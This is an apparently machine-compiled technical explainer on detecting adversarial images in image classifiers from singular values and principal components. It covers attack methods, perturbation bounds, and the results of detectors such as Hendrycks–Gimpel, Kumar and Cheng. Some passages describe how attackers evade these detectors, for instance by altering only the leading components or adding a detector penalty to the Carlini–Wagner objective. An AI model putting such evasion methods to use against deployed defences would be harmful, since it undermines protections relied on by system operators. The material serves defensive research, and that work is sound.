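# Detecting adversarial images from their singular values and frequencies

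## What are the low-rank and high-rank parts of an image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied examples are images. An attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a neural network that assigns each image a label such as "truck" or "airplane") switches to a different label. The difference between the altered image and the clean one is called the perturbation. Building classifiers that resist such changes has proved difficult, and some researchers have instead tried to detect the altered images and reject them.

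A digital image is a grid of numbers, or matrix. Most images can be split into a few strong patterns, which carry nearly all of what people see, and many weak ones, which carry very little. The strong patterns make up the low-rank part of the image, and the weak ones make up the high-rank part. One family of detectors looks for signs of tampering in one of these parts, or compares the classifier's outputs on the full image and on a version with some of the patterns removed.

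### Measuring the change

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used distances for measuring changes to an image. The maximum change, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on it is called epsilon (ε). Pixel values in this literature usually run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows every value in an 8-bit image to change by up to eight of its 255 steps. The Euclidean distance, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.

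These distances can give very different results. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L∞ of 1, the largest possible, but an L2 of only 1. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 8/255 gives an L∞ of 0.031 but an L2 of about 12. Two images can also be a small distance apart and still look different to people. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows a digit that looks like a 6, but changing one pixel makes it look like a 5, even though the two images differ by less than 1% in L2.

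Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Much of a neural network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. Suppose a sum has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε increases the sum by ε × m × n. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5, although no input has moved by more than 0.007. In their demonstration, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On that network's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

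### The main attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two kinds. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging change within a given size limit ε, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The difference matters for detection because a fixed-budget attack often changes the image more than is needed to fool the classifier, and larger changes are easier to detect.

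The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also has a fixed budget, but it takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

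DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, uses a linear approximation of the network, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary between labels until the label changes, which keeps the Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original small. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) tries to alter few pixels. It ranks pixels by how strongly each one pushes the output towards a wrong label chosen by the attacker, changes the top pair, and ranks again. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) reports that JSMA succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, and changed about 4% of the input values on average.

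The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is also a minimum-norm attack, searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x is the clean image, the first term is the squared Euclidean distance, and ℓ is a penalty that falls as the wrong label gains on its rivals. A binary search sets the constant c. If c is too small, the search favours closeness and the label never changes, while a c that is too large yields a needlessly big perturbation. The attacker can also choose how far ahead the wrong label must finish. At the lowest setting the attack stops when the wrong label is barely in front.

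AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. They tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it on 1,024 validation images per model.

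### Splitting one grid of numbers

Take a greyscale image, or a single colour channel, as a matrix A with m rows and n columns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each u is a list of m numbers and each v a list of n numbers, both scaled to length 1. The product uvᵀ is a grid the size of the image whose rows are all multiples of vᵀ. The u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The weights σ are the singular values, all positive and ordered from largest to smallest. There are r of them, where r is the rank of the matrix, the smallest number of such grids that can be added together to make the image.

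An image's rank is only loosely related to how complex it looks. A picture of vertical stripes has rank one, however fine the stripes, because all its rows are identical. A one-pixel diagonal line from corner to corner of a 28 × 28 grid has rank 28, and its singular values are all equal, so it has no strong patterns to separate from weak ones. In ordinary pictures, the singular values usually fall off steeply. In the handwritten 2 that Kumar decomposes, for example, the first five are much larger than the rest.

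Truncation keeps the first k terms of the sum and drops the rest. The result, A_k, is the low-rank part, and A − A_k is the high-rank part. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to A. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) gives the theorem for the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value, but the theorem also holds for Euclidean distance. It does not fix k, so researchers choose where the low-rank part ends, and their choices differ between papers.

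An image of four pixels is small enough to split by hand. Let its top row be 0.9, 0.7 and its bottom row 0.7, 0.9. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. That product has 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30 in both diagonal places and 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26 in the two others. A matrix of this form has eigenvalues 1.30 + 1.26 = 2.56 and 1.30 − 1.26 = 0.04, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The singular values are therefore 1.6 and 0.2, and multiplying out the two terms gives:

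```
 0.9  0.7       0.8  0.8        0.1  -0.1
            =              +
 0.7  0.9       0.8  0.8       -0.1   0.1

  image         low-rank        high-rank
                part (k = 1)    part
```

The low-rank part is an even grey and the high-rank part is a faint chequerboard. Each part's share of the image is measured by its energy, the sum of its squared pixel values. The whole image has an energy of 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 2.60, which is also the sum of the squared singular values, 2.56 + 0.04. So the low-rank part has 98.5% of the energy and the high-rank part has 1.5%. The tail energy is the energy in the terms from a chosen position to the last, here 0.04.

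We can test the theorem on this example by comparing the truncated picture with another rank-one picture, made by repeating the top row so that both rows are 0.9, 0.7. This second picture differs from the original by 0.2 at each of the two bottom pixels, so its Euclidean distance from the original is about 0.28. The truncated picture differs by 0.1 at each of the four pixels, so its distance is only 0.2.

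If a perturbation is written as a matrix E, its energy (its squared L2 norm) is also the sum of its squared singular values. But the low-rank part of the adversarial image A + E is generally not the sum of the low-rank parts of A and E, because the SVD computes a new set of patterns for each matrix. The Fourier transform instead splits every image of a given size into the same set of waves, from coarse to fine.

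### Colour

A colour image has three channels, one grid each for red, green and blue. Jere and colleagues decompose each channel separately, keep k singular values in each, and recombine the channels.

Kumar instead places the channels along the diagonal of one large matrix and fills the rest with zeros, so a 32 × 32 colour image becomes a 96 × 96 matrix. The singular values of this matrix are those of the three channels, pooled and sorted again. Keeping the largest k can preserve more of one channel than another.

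Another option is to join the channels row by row. A 224 × 224 colour photograph then becomes a matrix with 224 rows and 672 columns, and one pattern can span all three colours. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) arranges images this way. A photograph has different singular values when its channels are joined than when they are separate, so the same k may mean different things in different papers.

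### Two kinds of principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of data points and finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. It orders these directions, called the principal components, by variance. Papers on adversarial images apply PCA to two very different sets of points.

In dataset PCA, each image is one point. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, centre the training images about zero, compute their covariance matrix C, and decompose it as C = UΣUᵀ. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. Each component is a pattern the size of a whole image, and all images share the same components. They then whiten each image x by computing Σ^(−1/2)Uᵀx, which divides the image's coefficient on each component by the standard deviation of the training images along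 that component. Whitening magnifies changes along components where normal images vary little. For example, a change of 0.01 along a component with a standard deviation of 0.001 becomes a change of 10.

Dataset PCA requires more computation and memory as images grow. For 224 × 224 colour photographs, the covariance matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. Partly for this reason, *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* uses single-image PCA, which treats the rows of one image as the data points. A photograph becomes 224 points with 672 coordinates each, and the method needs no other images.

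Single-image PCA subtracts the mean row from the joined-up colour matrix and then takes the SVD. In the four-pixel image, the mean row is (0.8, 0.8), and subtracting it leaves only the chequerboard. The first principal component is therefore the pattern that the SVD put last. The effect is less extreme in real photographs, which have many more patterns, but a photograph's fifth principal component is still not the same as its fifth singular pattern.

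Dataset PCA uses the same axes for every image, so a perturbation adds its own coefficients to those of the clean image. Single-image PCA and the SVD compute new axes for each image, so a perturbation changes both the axes and the coefficients. A result about the "small components" in dataset PCA therefore may not hold for single-image PCA or the SVD, and vice versa.

The terminology adds to the confusion, because papers use "lower-ranked" for opposite ends of the scale. Hendrycks and Gimpel use "lower-ranked" or "later" for components with little variance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, discuss the same detector and call these components "later" but also "larger", apparently because their index numbers are larger. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere and colleagues use "lower-ranked" for the components with the largest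 singular values. So when Hendrycks and Gimpel find that adversarial images put abnormal weight on lower-ranked components, and Jere and colleagues find that networks trained to resist attack rely more on lower-ranked components, they mean different components.

### Scoring a detector

A typical detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Kumar, for example, flags any image whose score falls outside the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of clean training images. This fixes the false positive rate at about 10% before any attack.

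Hendrycks and Gimpel compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose three clean images score 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial images score 3, 5 and 6. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. A threshold of 4.5 would detect two of the three adversarial images and flag no clean ones. A threshold of 2.5 would detect all three but also flag one clean image.

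### What the attacker knows

All of these figures depend on the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the machine-learning system. White-box attackers know everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about it, though they may be able to submit images and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

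In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner separately classify attackers by how much they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to evade it and fool the classifier at once. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead, since adversarial examples for one model tend to work on another.

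An attack can therefore be white-box towards the classifier without taking the detector into account. The detection rates in Kumar's paper and in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* come from such attacks. An adaptive attack also takes the detector into account. One can be built by adding a second penalty to the Carlini–Wagner formula, which rises when the detector would flag the image, so that the attack searches for an image that is misclassified and also escapes detection. Carlini and Wagner consider the zero-knowledge test the easiest of the three for a defence to pass, and reason that a detector that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers.

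## Why should a tiny change show up in the smallest singular values?

An attack replaces the clean image A with A + E. Detectors such as Kumar's, which measures an image's tail energy, work only if the smallest singular values change noticeably even when E is tiny. The argument that they do comes from perturbation theory, which studies how small changes to a matrix affect its singular values and singular vectors. This argument holds only for some kinds of E.

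### How far the singular values can move

Let σᵢ be the i-th singular value of the clean image and σᵢ′ the i-th singular value of the altered one. Two bounds hold for every matrix and every perturbation. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give the first, Weyl's bound, as

|σᵢ′ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i

where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E, its largest singular value. Mirsky's bound limits the total movement:

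√[(σ₁′ − σ₁)² + (σ₂′ − σ₂)² + …] ≤ ‖E‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖E‖_F is the L2 size of the perturbation. Kumar takes both bounds from Stewart's survey *Perturbation Theory for the Singular Value Decomposition* (1990).

Neither limit depends on how large a singular value is to begin with. Suppose an image has singular values 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and a perturbation raises each by 0.5:

| Clean value | Altered value | Relative change |
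|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 500% |

The energy of the last two singular values more than doubles, from 1.01 to 2.61, while the energy of the first two rises by about 1%, from 10,100 to 10,210.5. The first two gain far more energy (110.5 against 1.6), so the tail is a better place to look only because it starts out so low. Photographs differ so much in brightness and contrast that a 1% gain in the first two would be lost among the ordinary differences between images.

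One perturbation that does this is the sum of the image's four patterns uᵢvᵢᵀ, each with weight 0.5. Its spectral norm is 0.5 and its Frobenius norm is 1, so it reaches both limits.

Both bounds only limit how far a singular value can move, and it may move much less or not at all. Boutsikas, Drineas and Ipsen (2023) point out in *Small singular values can increase in lower precision* that Weyl's bound is inconclusive about small singular values. With ‖E‖ = 0.5, a singular value of 100 must end up between 99.5 and 100.5, while one of 0.1 can end up anywhere between 0 and 0.6. How much a small singular value changes depends on the structure of E, so the bound doesn't establish Kumar's expectation that every singular value smaller than ‖E‖ will change dramatically.

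### Which singular values move

When E is small, a more precise formula is available:

σᵢ′ ≈ σᵢ + uᵢᵀEvᵢ

To compute the added term, multiply the perturbation by the pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ pixel by pixel and sum the products. The result measures how much of that pattern E contains. (Kumar prints the term with u and v swapped, which generally gives a different number.)

The formula follows from the definition of a singular value. The altered image's i-th singular value equals u′ᵀ(A + E)v′, where u′ and v′ are its i-th left and right singular vectors. Replacing them with the clean image's vectors, uᵢ and vᵢ, gives exactly σᵢ + uᵢᵀEvᵢ. This introduces an error of only order ‖E‖², because rotating either singular vector slightly leaves uᵢᵀAvᵢ unchanged to first order.

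The four-pixel image from the previous section, with singular values of 1.6 (even grey) and 0.2 (chequerboard), shows what this means for a detector. Let an attacker change every pixel by 0.03:

- Brightening all four pixels raises the first singular value to 1.66. The second stays at 0.2, and so the tail energy stays at 0.04.
- Strengthening the chequerboard raises the second singular value to 0.26 and the tail energy to 0.068, an increase of 69%.
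- Weakening the chequerboard lowers the second singular value to 0.14 and the tail energy to 0.020, about half of what it was.

All three perturbations have the same L∞, L2 and spectral norms. They differ only in the pattern they contain and its sign.

The first-order formula becomes unreliable in two situations. One is when the singular value is no bigger than the perturbation. Take the singular values 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 again, and reverse the perturbation so that it pushes each down by 0.5. The formula puts the last at −0.4, but singular values cannot be negative, and the true value is 0.4. A push downwards has therefore quadrupled it. (The tail energy still falls, from 1.01 to 0.41, because the third value drops to 0.5.)

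The other is when two singular values lie close together. O'Rourke and colleagues give a two-by-two example, shown here with numbers filled in:

```
 1.01  0          -0.01  0.01       1.00  0.01
              +                 =
 0     0.99        0.01  0.01       0.01  1.00

   clean          perturbation        altered
```

The formula gives 1.00 for both of the altered matrix's singular values, but they are still 1.01 and 0.99. The change has only turned the singular vectors, by 45 degrees. *Infinitesimal Higher-Order Spectral Variations in Rectangular Real Random Matrices* (Luo, 2025) derives the higher-order terms of the expansion, but these help only when the singular value is distinct from its neighbours and from zero. Those conditions are closest to failing in the tail of an image, where singular values are small and crowded, so the formula is least reliable for the values that the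 detectors use.

### How far the patterns can turn

The limit on how far singular vectors can turn goes back to Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*. In the version that O'Rourke and colleagues use, the angle θ between the clean and altered first singular vectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σ₁ − σ₂)

For a singular vector further down the list, the numerator becomes 4‖E‖ and the denominator becomes the smaller of the two gaps between its singular value and the ones above and below. *Exploiting Low-Rank Objective Structure in Discrete Quadratic Optimization* (2026) gives the full theorem, in which the distance from zero also counts as a gap.

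Kumar's version is wrong because it has the larger of the two gaps in the denominator. Adding a third singular value of 100 to the two-by-two example, in its own row and column that the perturbation leaves alone, shows the error. The singular value of 1.01 then has a gap of about 99 above it and 0.02 below. Dividing by the larger gap would limit the turn to less than a fiftieth of a degree, but the true turn is 45 degrees. Dividing by the smaller gap bounds the sine of the turn at about 2.8, which correctly rules nothing out because a sine never exceeds 1.

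Kumar's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. The largest singular values of an image usually have wide gaps on both sides, so their patterns stay steady, while the small ones have close neighbours, so their patterns can turn freely. Ong, Ng and Kuo report in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition* that the singular values of real images fall off roughly exponentially, so the gaps shrink along with the values. If each singular value were 95% of the one before, the gap below a value of 100 would be 5, and the gap below a value of 1 would be 0.05.

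Ong and colleagues also hypothesise that this crowding causes adversarial examples, because a network's response to the crowded patterns is unstable. The bound alone does not establish this, because it concerns the axes of an image's SVD, while a classifier receives pixels. When two patterns with nearly equal singular values rotate into each other, the image can stay almost the same.

The same point also supports truncation. The low-rank part of an image depends on the space that its first k patterns span together, and O'Rourke and colleagues bound how far that space turns by 2‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁). The first k patterns can mix among themselves without harm if the gap after position k is wide, but the bound doesn't guarantee this when the cut falls among closely spaced singular values.

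### Noise and stripes of the same size

A realistic attack might use ε = 8/255. If it changes every pixel in one 224 × 224 colour channel by the full amount, up or down, the L2 size of E is 224 × 8/255, or about 7.0, and its energy is about 49.4, regardless of how the signs are arranged. The spectral norm ‖E‖, however, depends heavily on that arrangement.

First choose each sign by a coin toss. O'Rourke and colleagues cite the standard result that an n × n matrix of random ±1 entries has, with high probability, a spectral norm close to 2√n. Multiplying by ε gives 2ε√n, which here is about 0.94. The energy is spread over all 224 singular values of E, none of them much above 0.94. (For a matrix with H rows and W columns, the corresponding edge is the standard deviation of the entries times √H + √W, as Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, note.)

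If the signs instead form stripes or a chequerboard, the matrix has rank one, so all of its energy is in a single singular value of εn, about 7.0. That is more than seven times the spectral norm of the random pattern, although ε and the L2 norm are the same.

Adding such perturbations to a uniform mid-grey image shows the difference clearly. Every pixel of the unperturbed image is 0.5, so its first singular value is 0.5 × 224 = 112 and the rest are zero.

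| Perturbation | ‖E‖ | First singular value after | Energy from 2nd position on | Energy from 3rd position on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter | 7.0 | 119.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chequerboard | 7.0 | 112.0 | 49.4 | 0 |
| Random signs | 0.94 | about 112 | about 49 | about 48 |

A detector that measures energy from the third singular value onwards would catch the random pattern but miss the other two, although their spectral norms are far larger. A large ‖E‖ therefore doesn't guarantee a disturbed tail. It can even be a sign of an undisturbed one, because a perturbation of fixed L2 size has a large spectral norm only when it concentrates its energy in a few patterns.

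Random noise also changes the large singular values much less than Weyl's bound permits. If each entry of E is ε with a random sign, the first-order term uᵢᵀEvᵢ is a weighted sum of those signs, with a standard deviation of exactly ε for every i. A large singular value therefore typically moves by about 0.03, while Weyl's bound permits 0.94. O'Rourke and colleagues prove similar results for low-rank matrices. When the entries of E are random ±1 and the largest singular value is at least n, the change in that value depends on the rank of the clean matrix, not its dimensions. Their upper bounds also contain a term of order ‖E‖² divided by the singular value, so the upward push is stronger for smaller singular values.

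The same improvement applies to singular vectors. One simulation added random ±1 noise to a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two, with a largest singular value of 200 and a gap of 8 between that and the second. The noise has a spectral norm of about 40, so the general bound on the sine of the angle between the original and noisy singular vectors is 10, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. The observed sine was at most 0.2 with high probability, which means the vector turned by less than 12 degrees.

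### Why small singular values tend to rise

Since the first-order term for random noise is as likely to be negative as positive, it might seem that tail energy should fall as often as it rises. The squares explain why it does not. The energy of the altered image is

‖A + E‖_F² = ‖A‖_F² + 2 × (sum of the products of matching entries of A and E) + ‖E‖_F²

If the entries of E are independent and average zero, the middle term also averages zero, and the last term is always positive. So on average, noise adds its own energy to the image. Boutsikas and colleagues apply this calculation to rounding errors and show that if the large singular values keep the same total energy on average, the whole increase must go to the small ones.

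Their experiments are consistent with this. In one, they built a 4,096 × 256 matrix with 255 singular values between 0.01 and 100 and one of 0.001, then stored it in half precision, a 16-bit number format. The rounding raised the smallest singular value to 0.007 and left the large ones mostly unchanged.

The shape of that matrix matters. Stewart's short paper *A Note on the Perturbations of Singular Values* shows that, for a matrix with more rows than columns,

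σᵢ′² = (σᵢ + γᵢ)² + ηᵢ²

Here γᵢ may have either sign and comes from the part of E that lies in the space spanned by the clean matrix's columns. The term ηᵢ comes from the part outside that space and can only increase the singular value. A tall matrix leaves many dimensions outside its column space, but the columns of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so ηᵢ is zero and the increase is no longer guaranteed.

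For photographs, this means the treatment of colour matters. A single channel is square, but joining the channels gives a 224 × 672 matrix, and Stewart's result applies to its transpose. With random noise at ε = 8/255, ηᵢ is then at least about ε(√448 − √224), or 0.19, so no singular value can end up much below 0.19, however small it was in the clean photograph.

Boutsikas and colleagues also have a result that covers square matrices. Ignoring higher-order terms, the small singular values of A + E are at least those of a smaller matrix, which combines the clean image's tail with the part of E that falls within the tail's patterns. But the result requires a gap in the spectrum, with every singular value either below ‖E‖ or above 4‖E‖. For the random pattern above, no singular value can lie between 0.94 and about 3.8, so the result does not apply to a photograph whose singular values decline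 smoothly through that range.

The first example, which raised every singular value by 0.5, was therefore a simplification. *SVD Based Image Processing Applications* (2012), a review of the field, reports that noise in real images raises the middle singular values most in absolute terms and the smallest ones most in relative terms, while a few may fall.

### How quiet is a clean tail?

Small singular values are provably sensitive to noise-like change, but a detector can use this only if clean images have so little energy in their tails that the added energy stands out. The mid-grey image has no energy in its tail, so an added 49 units are unmistakable there, even though they are only 0.4% of the image's total. Real photographs always have some energy in their tails.

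Some of the background comes from storing the image in an 8-bit file, which rounds each pixel value to the nearest 1/255 and introduces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. If those errors behave like independent noise, they produce singular values of up to about 0.03 in a 224 × 224 channel. That is well below the random attack's 0.94, so rounding alone would not hide the attack.

The picture's content is a bigger obstacle. Grass, fur and film grain all put energy into the tail, and the amount varies from one photograph to the next. Liu and Lin (2012), in *Gaussian Noise Level Estimation in SVD Domain for Images*, met this problem when measuring ordinary camera-style noise. They used the tail of the singular values because the picture has less influence there, but they still had to correct for its content, which they did by adding a known amount of noise to each image. A detector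 that applies one threshold to all images does not correct for content.

Nothing in matrix theory implies that an attack's signs should be random, like coin tosses, either. An attacker chooses the signs of E from the classifier's gradients, which depend on the image and on what the network has learned. When Cho and colleagues decomposed PGD perturbations aimed at networks that encode faces, about 31 of the 512 singular values were larger than expected from pure noise, so those perturbations were partly noise and partly pattern.

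## Can the smallest components reveal an attack?

Some detectors measure an image against the weakest components of a dataset, and others use the smallest singular values of the image alone. Researchers have reported detection rates of around 90% or more for both. On MNIST, however, at least part of that success comes from the black border around each digit, and on photographs the results depend heavily on how much the attack changes the image.

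### The weakest components of a dataset

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses dataset PCA. It whitens each image, which gives every coefficient a variance of about 1 across the training images. It then keeps only the last coefficients, those on the components where normal images vary least, and uses the variance among them as its score. A high score suggests an attack.

They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs 32 pixels square, in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (colour photographs 64 pixels square). The attacks were FGSM, with a single step of 10/255, and an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. Both targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, and they kept only images to which the classifier gave that label with a probability above 50%.

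| Dataset | Components | Score uses components from | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 10,000th | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 784 | 700th | 100% | 100% |

On all three datasets, every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations above the average for clean images, and on MNIST every one scored more than ten billion above.

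Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They reran the iterative attack with an added penalty that kept the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. This attack produced no adversarial images on MNIST and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that normal-looking scores are hard to achieve, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

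### The black border

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result the following year and then looked for its cause. They used their own attack to find the nearest adversarial example for each test image, then compared the average size of the coefficients on each component between the original and adversarial images. The averages differed greatly on the late components but not on the early ones.

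The cause was the border of the images. MNIST's creators centred each digit on a larger grid, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always black. The last components consist mostly of these edge pixels. The last 74, which make up most of the 85 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's score uses, together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Because whitening divides by so little variance, it turns even a very faint grey in a corner into an enormous coefficient, which probably explains the ten billion standard deviations.

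An attack that isn't designed to evade the detector usually puts some grey in the border, so the detector works against it. But the signal comes from how MNIST's creators laid out the digits, and an attacker could remove it by leaving the border pixels black.

CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on that dataset. A difference in attack size may explain why this result seems to contradict the AUROC of 92.8%. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an L2 size of 0.43 in a companion experiment that used the same step size and penalty as their iterative attack. An FGSM step of 10/255 on every pixel value gives an L2 size of about 2.2.

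A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a perturbation spreads evenly over all 3,072 components, and clean images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along a late one. The perturbation then adds the following to a whitened variance that starts at about 1:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | L2 size | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 10/255 | 2.2 | 15 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack | 0.43 | 0.6 |
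| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.169 | 0.09 |

The standard deviation of 0.01 is only an illustration, and the two papers used different networks. Still, the ordering matches the results, with perfect detection of FGSM, good detection of the iterative attack and no visible difference for the smallest perturbations. Carlini and Wagner compared average coefficients and did not report an AUROC for CIFAR-10, so they may have missed a weak signal.

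### Leaving the late components alone

Carlini and Wagner also defeated the detector deliberately, by restricting the attack to the first k components. Because the axes are fixed, this attack leaves the late coefficients unchanged. The adversarial image therefore gets the same score as the clean one, and the detector flags it only if it would have flagged the original.

This suggests why Hendrycks and Gimpel's own attempt failed. Their attack could change the late components, with a penalty for scores outside a narrow band. On MNIST, changing one border pixel by 1/255 could move the score far outside that band. Freezing the late components avoids this problem.

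The restriction would still protect the classifier if it forced attackers to make much larger changes. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, which gives the classifier only the first K components of each image, so any successful attack has to change those components. They trained 26 small, fully connected networks on MNIST, with K between 9 and 784. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the one with all 784. But even the 25-component network was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard design for images.

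Carlini and Wagner then projected each digit onto its leading components, turned the result back into an image, and trained a convolutional network on these images. It was no more robust than a network of the same design trained on the original digits. Attackers therefore lost little or nothing by giving up the late components, at least on MNIST, the dataset used in these tests.

Applying PCA inside the network did not help either. A detector by Li and colleagues examines the principal components of a network's hidden layers. On MNIST, it caught only 62% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks at its first stage and flagged 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% of the attacks and flagged 40% of clean images.

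### A later detector for photographs

*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) combines an image's coefficients on the dataset's 32 weakest components with 13 measurements of how sharply the classifier's error curves around the image. An anomaly detector trained only on clean images scores all 45 numbers together. Unlike a single variance, this score can reveal an unusual combination of coefficients even when each one looks normal.

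They argue mathematically that an attack can raise the variance along a component from λ to at most λ + ‖E‖_F², so the relative increase can be largest where λ is smallest. Like Weyl's bound in the previous section, this limits the change but doesn't show that an attack comes near the limit. They therefore measured the change in variance on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Along the weakest component, FGSM perturbations came much closer to the limit than random noise did. This is direct evidence that at least one attack disproportionately affects weak components.

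The complete detector reached an AUROC of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 across eight attacks. When Cheng and colleagues replaced its features with coefficients on the 32 strongest components, the AUROC fell to 50%, which is no better than chance. The weak components alone gave 88.5%, and the curvature measurements alone gave 86.0%.

Large perturbations were again the easiest to detect. The AUROC was at least 99.9% for FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255, but 94.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 84.6% for DeepFool and 82.5% for an attack that changes one pixel. It was 98.9% for AutoAttack, but at ε = 0.3, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 76 out of 255 and is plainly visible.

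In another test, the attacker built the adversarial images for a different network from the one the detector was protecting, and the AUROC for DeepFool fell to 59.0%. The late coefficients depend only on the image and the dataset, so the drop suggests that much of the earlier success against DeepFool came from the curvature measurements.

Noise in clean images also lowered the detector's performance. When Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the clean test images, the overall AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.7% at a standard deviation of 8/255 and to 78.4% at 32/255. They did not test an attack designed to evade the detector. Such an attack could change only the other components, which would leave all 32 coefficients unchanged, and only the curvature measurements could then reveal it.

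### The tail energy of one image

Kumar uses the singular values of each image instead. The test learns its settings from clean training images alone:

1. Find the first position m at which the singular value is no more than 1% of the largest, for 95% of the training images.
2. For each training image, compute the tail energy ρ = σₘ² + σₘ₊₁² + …, up to the last singular value.
3. Record the 5th and 95th percentiles of ρ as the lower and upper thresholds.
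4. Flag any new image whose ρ falls outside the thresholds.

In the previous section's example, with singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the tail starts at the third position, because 1 is one per cent of the largest value. The perturbation raised ρ from 1.01 to 2.61. The test would flag the image if the upper threshold were 2, but not if it were 3.

The lower threshold matters too, because a perturbation can reduce the tail energy. The same position m applies to every image, and the thresholds do not depend on any particular attack. Kumar considers this the main advantage over earlier detectors, which needed retraining whenever the attacker changed methods.

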